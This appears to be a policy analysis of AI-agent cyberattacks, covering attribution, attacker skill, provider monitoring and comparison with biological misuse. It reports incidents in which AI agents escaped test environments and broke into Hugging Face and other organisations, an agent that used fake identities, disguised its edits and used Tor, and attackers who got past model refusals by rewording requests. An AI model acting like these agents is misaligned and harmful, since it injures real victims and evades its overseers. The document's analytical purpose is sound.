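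### Whether sophisticated attacks need sophisticated attackers

In September 2026 Anthropic argued that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It cited a lone activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator, each of whom had run campaigns against many victims. Anthropic judged that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is an expert judgement about what the same attackers could have done without AI, and Anthropic had no comparison group to test it.

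CSIS took a more cautious view in May. It argued that moderately skilled groups gain most from AI, because they know enough to check a model's work but used to lack the staff to operate quickly and widely. State hackers could already do most of what AI offers, and the least skilled criminals could not spot its mistakes. CSIS relied partly on an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike, which named the Akira ransomware group and North Korea among the likely beneficiaries. It also called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational".

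That last description is out of date. A month later, JadePuffer's agent ran nearly the whole technical side of an extortion attack. Anthropic then reported that agents had worked against several victims for hours or days with little human input, including in the ShinyHunters thefts and the campaign against thirty AI companies. Some of this activity had probably happened by the time CSIS was writing, but it was not yet public.

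CSIS's view of who benefits has held up better. The 3AM affiliate was already in the ransomware business, the GTG-10007 students were training for security work, and the ShinyHunters affiliates belonged to an established criminal network. Even the lone activist in GTG-50029 built custom scanning software, though AI helped with the coding. JadePuffer is the most likely exception, but nobody has identified its operator. None of these cases clearly involves someone without relevant experience breaking into a well-defended network, and it would take such a case to show that agents have removed the need for skill.

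The lack of such a case is only weak evidence that novices cannot do it. Investigators often don't learn an attacker's background, and Anthropic publishes its most notable cases, which may over-represent capable operators. The studies also lag behind the models. RAND's trial used models from 2025, and its second experiment used models that were well behind the best by the end of 2026. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders. A trial in which novices used current agents to attack an actively defended network would be far more informative than another contest on undefended machines.

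Anthropic and CSIS disagree less than they appear to. Anthropic mainly describes a fall in the number of skilled people an operation needs, while CSIS describes the minimum competence its operator must have. The number needed can fall a lot even if the minimum competence falls only a little. Suppose there are 1,000 experts and 10,000 moderately skilled people, and a large campaign once needed ten experts. At most 100 such campaigns could run at once. If one person from either group can now run a campaign with agents, up to 11,000 could run at once, even without any novices. The real number would be far lower because most of these people don't want to attack anyone, but a shortage of skilled people would no longer be what limits it.

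The need for skilled people is therefore a much weaker reason for leniency than it was in 2025, even if complete beginners still fail. It gives some protection against attacks that require patience, secrecy or a reliable way to collect a ransom, but very little against attackers who want to steal or destroy data on a poorly defended network. A developer that tests only whether its model turns novices into hackers could miss the larger change among people who know some security but used to lack a team.

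## Checking whether attacks can still be traced to the people behind them

Police have often broken up hacking groups by arresting one member and learning about the others. An operator who uses agents instead of a skilled team has fewer accomplices who might give them away, and one who works alone has none. But investigators may learn just as much from the agents' records.

The third reason for leniency is that hackers hold back because investigators can trace them. This requires investigators to identify the attacker and a court or government to be able to punish them. Punishment often failed even before agents existed, and agents mainly make identification harder.

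### How investigators identify an attacker

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), the classic account, describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels. It rejects the common view that attribution is a technical problem which the evidence either solves or doesn't. On the tactical level, investigators establish how the attackers got in and what they did. On the operational level, they combine those findings into a profile of the attacker, including likely resources and links to earlier intrusions. On the strategic level, they try to determine who was responsible, why, and how to respond. Investigators can succeed on one level and fail on the next. They may prove that two intrusions used the same rented server without learning who rented it, or learn that and still not know who gave the orders.

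Rid and Buchanan also argued that attribution is "what states make of it", because the result depends partly on how much a government thinks is at stake. A government can add evidence from intercepted messages, informants and its own break-ins, which a private victim usually can't do. Investigators have no standard method or common scale of confidence, so outsiders often can't judge how firm a public accusation is.

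Agents do not affect all kinds of evidence equally. The last column of this table is partly a forecast.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What agents change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical habits | A group's preferred tools and the order in which it uses them | Operators who use the same agents may start to look alike |
| Infrastructure | Servers, web addresses and accounts that link one attack to another | Agents can set these up and replace them quickly, but somebody still has to pay for them or steal them |
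| Language and working hours | The attackers' likely country | Models write fluently in many languages and run all night, but the operator's own messages may still give clues |
| Targets | Who would want the stolen data | Little, while operators still set the goals |
| Money | Who received the ransom | Little so far |
| Human mistakes | A real name, a home connection or a reused alias | The operator types less, but agents make mistakes too |

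A simplified calculation shows how such clues add up. Suppose five groups are equally likely suspects, and each clue is three times as likely to appear if the real culprit carried out the attack as if any other group did. One clue raises the probability assigned to the real culprit from 20% to 43%. Four independent clues (technique, infrastructure, language and targets) raise it to 95%. If the use of agents makes technique uninformative, the other three clues still raise it to 87%. If the attacker imitates another of the five groups, so that technique points to that group by a factor of three, the probability for the real culprit is still 82%.

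Real clues overlap, and the culprit may not be among the suspects, so investigators should be less confident than this. But they can lose one kind of evidence, or even be misled by it, and still identify the right culprit. Attackers planted false clues long before they had AI agents. When Russian military hackers disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics, they used code made to resemble North Korean malware, and researchers recognized the imitation within weeks.

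### Attackers whom nobody can arrest

Naming attackers does little to restrain them if their own government protects them. In *Attribution by Indictment*, Keitner counted more than a dozen US indictments since 2014, ten of them from 2018, that implicated China, Iran, Russia or North Korea in hacking. Few people charged in such cases appear in an American court. Keitner treats the indictments as a way to define and enforce norms for how states behave, which is slower and less certain than imprisoning someone.

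Many criminals have had similar protection, because some governments tolerate ransomware groups that attack only foreigners. The threat of being traced was therefore always strongest for people in countries that prosecute hackers, and weak for many of the groups that did the most damage.

Agents could make the threat of prosecution matter more. Anthropic found agent-run operations in a growing number of countries. If many of the new attackers live in places like Western Europe, courts will be able to prosecute more of them, provided police can identify them.

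### What agents left behind when they imitated known groups

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, argue that agents make it harder to identify attackers by their techniques. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a well-resourced hacking group that usually works for a state. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue has a public profile of each major group. The researchers, several of whom work for the security company Alias Robotics, turned five of these profiles into instructions for agents. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with Alias's own scaffolding, and each had to attack a simulated network the way its assigned group would.

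One network imitated a technology company and had about 20 machines. The other imitated a health-care provider and a government agency, had about 15 machines, and kept its parts more strictly separated. On both networks, another agent acted as defender and had 30 minutes to prepare. The defender also used Opus 4.6 in half the runs and a smaller model from Alias in the other half. The researchers tried each combination of five groups, two networks and two defenders only once, for a total of 20 runs of about six hours each.

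On the company network, the attackers took over between 2 and 12 machines in every run. On the other network, they took over none in nine of the ten runs and two in the tenth, after the defender's session had ended.

The researchers then checked how many of the techniques the agents used on the company network appear in the official profile of the group they were imitating.

| Imitated group | Usual attribution | Techniques observed | In the group's profile | Match |
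|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russian foreign intelligence | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | Russian military intelligence | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | Chinese state-sponsored group | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | Russian military intelligence | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | North Korean intelligence | 38 | 21 | 55% |

The agents also did many of the same things whichever group they were imitating. All 20 attacks started with the same kinds of scanning and password guessing. In 8 of the 10 runs on the company network, the agents took over the defenders' monitoring software, although none of the profiles suggested it. The attacks differed by group only in their later stages, for example in how the agents obtained and used stolen credentials.

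Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with a suitable model can now pass for a state group, because most of the techniques match. They also conclude that agents' traces are too generic to tell one group from another. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because convincing imitations would send investigators after the wrong group, while generic traces would leave them without a suspect. The researchers answer that agents look alike early in an attack and differ later on. That fits their data, but it also means that investigators who can reconstruct a whole attack have more to work with than the word "collapse" in the paper's subtitle suggests.

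The data support the claim about early stages better than the claim about impersonation. A 71% match with APT28 means little unless we know how well the same attacks matched the other four groups. Many groups share common techniques, so an agent that wasn't told to imitate anyone might also score well. No analysts tried to attribute the attacks, so there is no evidence that the imitations would have fooled one. For each profile, the agents also used at most about a third of the techniques that were possible on these networks. None of them wrote custom malware, encrypted its control channels or removed evidence. An experienced analyst would probably find that odd in an attack by Russian foreign intelligence.

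A simulated network also has no ransom payments, hosting bills or secrets that only one country would want, so the experiment tests only technical habits and none of the other evidence investigators use. It used one attacking model and one main set of scaffolding, which may explain much of the similarity. A preliminary check with different scaffolding also produced recognisable imitations of two groups. Real attackers choose among many models and frameworks, and investigators may learn to use those choices as clues.

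The experiment gives good reason to distrust attribution based on the first steps of an attack. Shared hacking toolkits had already made such evidence less reliable. But the experiment cannot show that attribution by technique no longer works, because it included only 20 runs and nobody tried to attribute them.

### Operators whom investigators could still recognise

Anthropic concluded more narrowly, from real attacks, that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation. Investigators used to infer that a state was behind a campaign with custom tools and dozens of targets, but they can't safely do so once a lone activist can run one. Even before, sophistication only narrowed the list of suspects to well-resourced attackers. CSIS has also warned that AI complicates attribution.

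Anthropic could still link GTG-20006, a suspected Russian espionage group, to public reporting on APT29, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. APT29 is also the group that the agents in the experiment imitated most closely. Anthropic's evidence included a Russian-speaking operator who used an online alias, the group's methods and its choice of targets. GTG-20006 repeatedly attacked Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats. It also stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built.

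Targets like these are harder to fake than techniques. Someone who wanted to frame Russia could attack the same organisations, but would have to run a long campaign to collect information that the attacker might have no use for.

The case is still only limited evidence that attribution works. Anthropic claims only that its findings are consistent with the earlier reporting. It could also study how the group used Anthropic's models, which victims cannot do. The group's agents removed some of the usual clues by reworking the group's malware and placing it on disposable servers, so samples from two victims may have less in common than they used to.

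Other operators were much less careful. One French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate exposed an attack server and also uploaded material to a public website from inside a victim's network. The same person ran a shop for stolen payment cards at a web address that imitated the French police. Another attacker in the same criminal network claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also extorted. If that is true, the payments give investigators a lead that agents did nothing to hide.

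Anthropic caught all of these people, but others have stayed hidden, such as the operator behind JadePuffer.

### How the risk of exposure grows with scale

An operator who attacks more organisations gives investigators more chances to find a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that each intrusion independently has a 2% chance of exposing the operator. The probability of staying hidden after *n* intrusions is then 0.98^*n*, which is 92% after 4 intrusions, 67% after 20, 55% after 30 and 2% after 200. On these assumptions, agents that let an operator carry out more intrusions also make the operator more likely to be exposed.

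The 2% is invented, however, and the chances are unlikely to be independent, because some operators are far more careful than others. Suppose that 90% of operators have a 0.2% chance of exposure per intrusion and the other 10% have an 18% chance. The average is still about 2%. But 85% of operators now remain hidden after 30 intrusions, and 60% after 200, because investigators catch the careless ones quickly but rarely catch the rest.

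Agents may also repeat the same mistake in every attack. If the software that runs them leaves the operator's address in every victim's logs, the first competent investigator may find it. An operator whose agents leave no useful evidence may be almost as safe from being traced after 200 intrusions as after ten.

Investigators can improve their chances by combining evidence from several victims, since two partial clues may identify someone when neither would alone. To do that, they have to realise that the same operator attacked those victims. The similarity that Balassone and colleagues found could do the most harm here, because when many operators use the same free agents, investigators may mistake them for one operator or be unable to tell which attacks came from the same one.

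More attacks would also strain the police. If they can properly investigate 50 intrusions a year and the number of intrusions rises from 500 to 5,000, the share they investigate falls from 10% to 1%. If an operator's risk of being identified falls in proportion, from 2% to 0.2% per intrusion, the operator has a 67% chance of staying hidden after 200 intrusions. Investigators can use AI to handle more cases, but they would have to work ten times as fast to keep investigating 10% of intrusions.

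Even when attribution succeeds, it usually comes after the harm. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 29 minutes between an attacker's first access and their arrival on a second machine, with 27 seconds in the fastest case. Anthropic described a breach in which the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. Governments take far longer to blame an attacker publicly. WannaCry spread in May 2017, and the United States blamed North Korea that December. NotPetya spread in June 2017, and the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military in February 2018. US prosecutors charged six officers in October 2020.

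An operator who completes 200 intrusions in a month has harmed every victim before a six-month investigation ends. The prospect of arrest can still deter people from attacking, especially those who hope to make a career of crime. It has less effect on someone who plans one large attack and expects to disappear, or who doesn't care about being caught.

### An attack that nobody ordered

Attribution normally ends with a person or government that wanted the attack to happen, but nobody wanted the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, with some of their safeguards off. Agents running on these models broke out of the test environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production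 machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion but did not know who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company had used AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days, and had reported the attack to law enforcement. In Rid and Buchanan's terms, it had done the tactical work very well but had not answered the strategic question of who was responsible.

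OpenAI did not recognise its own agents at first either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, which initially seemed unrelated to the breach. On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after discovering that its attacker had them, and its investigation had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

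Nine days after the agents first accessed Hugging Face's production systems, Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out where the agents came from by sharing what they knew. That is very fast, but a criminal would not have contacted the victim. The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI anyway, but a criminal would more likely have used a rented or hijacked server, whose name would have revealed less.

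Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline of about 17,600 actions, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes it. The company could reconstruct these actions because, while stopping the intrusion, it had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and Hugging Face deciphered most of them with the help of an open-weight model. Agents that record everything they do can therefore leave better evidence than a human hacker, if investigators obtain the records.

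Schneier asked why US prosecutors were not charging OpenAI with computer crime. He compared the breach with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers. The courts convicted him because he had intended the access, even if he hadn't intended the damage. OpenAI had meant its agents to stay inside a test environment. Investigators can trace an attack to a company beyond serious doubt without settling whether anyone committed a crime. Schneier also suggested that the same breach by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. If so, the danger is that a victim correctly identifies the source of an accident but mistakes it for a state attack.

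Other tests went wrong in similar ways. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic found the break-ins in late July by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the earliest dated from April. It reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the break-in, so neither could have begun tracing the attacker.

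The agents in AISI's *Incident Report* did more to hide what they were doing. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. One agent created several fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

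That agent also used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's security staff noticed the Tor traffic leaving their own systems and shut down the tests within about an hour. The people the agent contacted could not see it leaving those systems. The agents in the imitation experiment did not try to remove evidence, but this case suggests that others may do so without being specifically told to.

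In the Anthropic and AISI cases, the organisation running the agents discovered the attack and held the records that explained it. A provider may be in a similar position when criminals use its models, but if they run an open-weight model on private machines, the operator holds the records instead.

### Whether biological attacks are harder to trace

The best-known investigation of a biological attack took more than eight years. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to US senators and news organisations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI spent years investigating the wrong scientist, and the government later agreed to pay him about $5.8 million. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The FBI closed the case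 in February 2010.

Genetic evidence narrowed the search but did not identify a person. Scientists found four unusual mutations in the spores and looked for them in about a thousand samples collected from laboratories. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced those eight to one flask that Ivins kept. But more than a hundred people could have had access to its contents, so investigators also relied on ordinary evidence, such as his hours in the laboratory and his emails. In 2011 a panel of the US National Research Council found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

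Investigators may not even realise that an outbreak was an attack. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers. Investigators learned that the contamination was deliberate about a year later, after the commune's leader publicly accused some of his former associates.

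Genetic attribution has improved since these cases. In 2020 Ethan Alley and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise which of more than 1,300 laboratories had designed a piece of engineered DNA. It was right 70% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a random guess. That is accurate enough to give investigators a useful lead, but it is weak proof. Like attribution by hacking technique, the method relies on designers' habits, so it needs earlier examples of a laboratory's work, and someone could copy another laboratory's style. It is also little help if an attacker grows a natural pathogen without altering it.

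Hacks are probably easier to attribute than biological attacks, although two old cases are a small sample. Computers record much of what intruders do, and investigators can compare thousands of past attacks. Biological attacks are so rare that investigators get little practice. Experts can therefore often name the group behind a major hack within months, while the anthrax investigation took seven years to settle on a suspect.

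A biological attacker is usually easier to arrest, though. Someone has to obtain the pathogen, grow it and release it, which normally puts a person in a laboratory and at the scene, where police can look for witnesses and physical evidence. A hacker can do everything from a country that won't extradite them. So although hacking was probably easier to attribute than a biological attack, it is doubtful that hackers ever had more reason than biological attackers to expect punishment.

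The ability to trace attackers was therefore a poor reason to restrict AI use for hacking less than for biology, even before agents. It did little to restrain state hackers and protected criminals, and agents have not changed that. It did more to restrain people within reach of the police, and it still restrains them somewhat because they continue to expose servers, collect payments and reuse aliases. Agents probably weaken that restraint on careful operators in the same countries, who no longer need accomplices and can carry out hundreds of break-ins before an investigation has properly begun.

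## Checking whether the company running the model can see and stop an attack

Investigators usually start work after a victim notices a break-in, but the company running the attacker's model may be able to act sooner. An agent has to call the model before every step, so if the model runs on a provider's servers, the agent's part of the attack passes through the provider's systems, and the provider can refuse the next call. Autonomy may therefore make attacks easier to trace in one way, because an agent sends the provider its commands and their results, whereas a hacker who works by hand and asks a chatbot occasional questions reveals only fragments of the attack.

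Providers have less chance to interrupt biological misuse because they cannot withdraw advice once someone has read it and cannot see any laboratory work. But some biological work also spans many sessions. In September 2026, Anthropic described a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Another scientist used Claude to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour, which left almost no time to intervene. Anthropic did not claim that either scientist intended harm.

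Some help with hacking is just as permanent. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes someone with little programming knowledge who used a model to build a tool for knocking websites offline. The model began to resist only after it had supplied the basic tool.

### What a provider can see

Most of the attackers Anthropic catches already use agentic tools. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the 832 banned accounts they studied had misused Claude Code. The difficulty is recognising an attack among many similar requests from honest users.

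The operators of GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign, claimed to work for security companies and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* argues that the evidence was in the sequence of requests, which over time covered more of each target, confirmed particular weaknesses, gained deeper access and extracted more data. A filter that judges each request separately misses this pattern.

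Anthropic noticed the campaign because it lasted so long. Nobody else seems to have detected it, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). Anthropic could see activity against about thirty organisations, each of which could see only the activity against itself.

Security companies that test their clients' systems produce similar sequences, and a provider often can't check whether a client has agreed to the test. Suppose 100,000 accounts do security work and 100 of them belong to attackers. If a detector catches 90 of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags about 1,000 honest users, and only about one in twelve flagged accounts belongs to an attacker. Banning every flagged account would shut out many defenders, but having staff check each account before banning it would give attackers more time.

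Some customers also use services that keep no record of what they send. Anthropic found that a platform for virologists had used such a service to hide its content. A filter can still block a request as it arrives, but nobody can later search past requests for a pattern.

### What a provider can do

A provider can block a request, close an account, warn victims and inform the authorities. After detecting GTG-1002, Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

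None of these steps removes an attacker from a victim's network. Anthropic saw evidence that GTG-1002's operators had handed other teams lasting access to victims' networks. Those teams might have continued without Claude, so warning the victims can matter more than closing the accounts.

Cutting off the model hurts an attacker most when AI agents carry out most of the attack. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public tracker, lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and mid-November 2026 in which attackers used AI or probably did. It classes 25 as run by AI on its own, 67 as semi-autonomous and 197 as human attacks with AI assistance. In most of those 197, the attackers could presumably have continued more slowly without the model. The tracker counts only published reports, so these proportions may not hold for attacks in general.

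### How long attacks ran

Anthropic reported four of the cases in the table below, and outsiders uncovered the other three. Gambit Security investigated the attack on Mexican government agencies. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who used a developer's stolen copy of Claude Code. The security company CrowdStrike found four more hacking groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article.

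| Case | How long the activity ran | Harm | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Unknown before detection; bans followed over ten days | A handful of about 30 organisations entered | Anthropic |
| GTG-50014, attacks using one stolen key | About three weeks | A French retail chain entered, other organisations attacked | Anthropic |
| GTG-50020, attacks on AI companies | About four days | About 30 attacked, number entered not published | Anthropic |
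| GTG-50029, lone activist | About a month | At least 14 of 42 organisations entered | Anthropic |
| Mexican agencies | Late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 | Nine agencies entered, 195 million people's records taken | Gambit Security |
| Stolen copy of Claude Code | From February 2026, discovered in June | At least 14 companies entered | OALABS Research |
| Four hacking groups | May to August 2026 | At least 15 organisations entered by one group alone | CrowdStrike |

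The ten days in the GTG-1002 case are counted from when Anthropic detected the operation. Anthropic gave no start date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. The other durations measure how long the activity ran, which may differ from how long a provider took to notice it.

In all seven cases, the attackers had entered at least one organisation before a provider stopped them. But providers have little to report when they block an attack at the first request, so published cases are better evidence about late detection than about early blocking.

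The Mexican case shows that a provider can have evidence of an attack without acting on it in time. Claude executed thousands of commands on government networks. Yet Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) reports that researchers learned of the campaign only after recovering material from the attacker's servers. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts and said its models had refused to help. The state of Jalisco and Mexico's electoral institute, both on Gambit's list of victims, said they had not found a breach of their systems.

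In the OALABS case, the owner of a hijacked server discovered the intrusion and copied the attacker's files. These contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, in which the models flagged only ten policy violations. The attacker usually got past these by rewording the request and stressing that the work was authorised. Each violation could have prompted a review of the whole account. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* adds that the attacker even asked Claude to edit a résumé containing their full name.

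That attacker also seems to have had little expertise and often gave the agent only vague instructions. The case is therefore better evidence than the four attacks examined earlier that novices can break into real companies, although it is unclear how well those companies were defended.

Providers have been slow to notice attacks even by their own agents. In the record Schneier quotes, OpenAI's monitoring flagged nothing unusual until six days after its agents' last known action against Hugging Face. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* praised Anthropic for auditing itself and finding its models' break-ins, but said the company could have been faster.

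Agents give a provider more activity to see but less time to react, and a delay matters more when an attack is fast. GTG-50029 entered at least 14 organisations in about a month. If the break-ins came at an even pace, stopping the activist after ten days would have spared about nine of them. GTG-50020 attacked about thirty companies in four days. At an even pace, stopping that campaign after one day would have spared about 22 companies, but stopping it after ten days would have spared none.

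### Stolen and resold access

The activist in GTG-50029 worked entirely through stolen access keys, codes that let a customer's software use a model. The activist's software switched between keys, so Anthropic could see the requests, but they blended in with those of the keys' legitimate owners. To stop such an attack, a provider may have to disable a key that an innocent company's products depend on. The owner may help detect the theft by noticing an unexpected bill.

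Anthropic points out that criminals can resell a stolen key, or use it to run agents at someone else's expense and hide who is responsible. GTG-50020 and the ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys once they had them. In every such case, the keys came from customers' systems, and the attackers did not break into Anthropic.

There is now a market for this access. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The software it gave them also stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Resellers add new stolen keys and logins as the old ones run out.

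Resellers also make it harder to connect the steps of an attack, because they can mix several people's work in one account. The account used for the poxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A provider that closes such an account cuts off all of the customers using it, but may not learn who any of them were.

Bans do not keep determined users out for long. Anthropic banned the operator of the virologists' platform in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. Anthropic also closed nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used in a separate campaign to copy Claude's abilities, which it attributed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Most criminals lack Alibaba's resources, but they can buy access from the same kinds of resellers.

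### Several providers, or none

An attacker can also split an operation among several providers so that each sees only part of it. Irregular warns that no single company might be able to reconstruct the whole. The attackers in the Mexican and OALABS cases each used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But Claude did most of the hacking in both, so Anthropic could have recognised the attacks from its own records.

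A ban is also less effective against attackers who use several models. One of CrowdStrike's four groups reached Claude through a service in China that could fall back on other AI tools. Some of the groups combined Claude with DeepSeek's open-weight models and exploited differences between the models' safeguards.

If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider sees the attack. Such models are easy to find. Alger (2026) reports that researchers at the security company ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", and that people had downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. Many of those downloads were probably for harmless purposes, but Cisco Talos saw one attacker give up on a model with safeguards and switch to an uncensored one, which completed the task.

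Most criminals whose methods are known still seem to rely on hosted models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in Talos' study used mostly closed models. ThreatDown (2026) found that most AI services sold to criminals either give access to a mainstream model or are scams. This evidence may exaggerate the share of attackers that providers can see. Talos worked from records that hosted tools leave on attackers' computers, and a careful operator with a private model is less likely to appear in such a study.

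### What providers have changed

After GTG-1002, Anthropic expanded its cyber classifiers and began prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks early. According to Guru and colleagues, by June 2026 it was developing ways to recognise patterns such as an agent carrying out many steps alone or choosing its next target. It had also begun to block some requests to its most capable models in real time. Blocking avoids the delay of an investigation but can still miss an attack whose individual steps look harmless.

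Attackers can respond by using older models. CrowdStrike found that they almost always used older ones, partly to save money, and the OALABS attacker used models at least a generation behind the best. Safeguards on the newest models therefore protect only against the extra ability those models provide. Newer safeguards have not stopped everyone, either. One group CrowdStrike described relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, which came out after Anthropic had started blocking some cyber requests.

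Companies also share more of what they find. Anthropic says it gives technical evidence about attackers to governments and other companies, and it worked with partners to take down the relay networks that the virologists' platform had used. Sharing is the most direct way to counter attacks spread across several providers. But companies have to share within hours to stop a fast attack, and the published cases do not show them doing so.

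Anthropic describes these changes without giving a detection rate or a typical delay, so outsiders can't tell how well the changes work. Counting bans would not help much, because more bans could mean either better detection or more attackers. A provider could instead hire testers to run simulated attacks through ordinary accounts without warning its monitoring staff. It could then publish the share detected, the median time to detection and how many simulated victims the testers had reached by then. The tests would also need to cover stolen keys and older models, since attackers use both.

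### Verified accounts, stolen accounts and self-run models

A provider's ability to see and stop an attack gives the most protection when the attacker uses a verified account. The provider knows who is responsible and can compare the work with what the customer said it would be, and a banned customer needs a new identity to return. But providers loosen their blocks for verified users, so they depend more on noticing misuse afterwards. Attackers have begun to target trusted-access programmes because of these looser blocks. Anyone who took over a verified account would also be acting under a trusted customer's name.

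If an attacker uses a stolen or resold account, the provider can still see the attack and cut it off, but it may not learn who the attacker is. The evidence so far suggests that detecting and stopping an attack can take weeks, and that the attacker can often find another account. Cutting off access may still protect later targets of a slow campaign, but it does little for the first victims or for companies attacked within hours.

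A provider cannot see or stop an attack when the attackers run the model themselves. Stricter limits on hosted models could push more attackers to run their own, and providers would then no longer see attacks they might have stopped. Hosted models are still about half a year ahead of open-weight ones, which gives attackers a reason to accept the risk that a provider is watching. That reason is weaker when an open-weight model is good enough for the attack they have in mind.

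## Deciding whether cyber misuse now belongs with biological misuse

Even if agents had removed all three reasons for leniency, that alone would not show that developers should restrict hacking as strictly as biology, because there have always been other reasons to treat the two fields differently.

Developers could also reach parity by loosening their limits on biology, as Anthropic partly did in August 2026. Supporters of the argument want tighter limits on hacking, so they need to show that hacking agents could do harm comparable to biological misuse, or that little besides the model's safeguards would stop them.

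### Reasons for leniency that agents leave in place

Four other reasons for leniency don't assume that a person carries out the attack. One is dual use. Biology is dual-use too, but far fewer people need help with dangerous biology in their daily work. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that small and medium-sized organisations, which include much of critical infrastructure, could gain the most from AI because they lack money and experts. Strict limits would therefore be hardest on defenders with few alternatives.

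Software makers can also repair a flaw once and send the fix to everyone, whereas a vaccine maker has to develop a new product, manufacture millions of doses and persuade people to take them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* expects attackers to soon have models that find unknown flaws, and recommends that organisations patch quickly and use AI to detect and repair problems before anyone exploits them. These measures help least where patching is slow, as it often is at regional utilities and health-care providers.

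A third advantage is that an organisation with good backups can restore systems that an attacker has wiped or encrypted. But backups don't undo theft or repair machinery. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that an attack on the power grid could burn out transformers that take years to replace.

Finally, a pathogen spreads from person to person, copying itself in each person it infects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats this as a qualitative difference from weapons with local effects. Computer worms also copy themselves, but staff can disconnect an infected computer, wipe it and reinstall its software.

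These differences make the worst biological outcome far worse than any hack so far. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Even at $1 million per life, less than a tenth of what US regulators commonly assume, the loss comes to about $15 trillion. That is roughly 1,500 times the damage from the 2017 NotPetya attack, which BlueDot's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* puts at more than $10 billion.

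Probability matters as well as severity. If unrestricted models added a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that bad, the expected loss would be $15 billion a year. Hacking agents would match that if they caused three attacks the size of NotPetya every two years. Nobody knows the true probability, so this comparison only illustrates that hacking could match biological misuse in average yearly harm without any single attack doing nearly as much damage as a pandemic.

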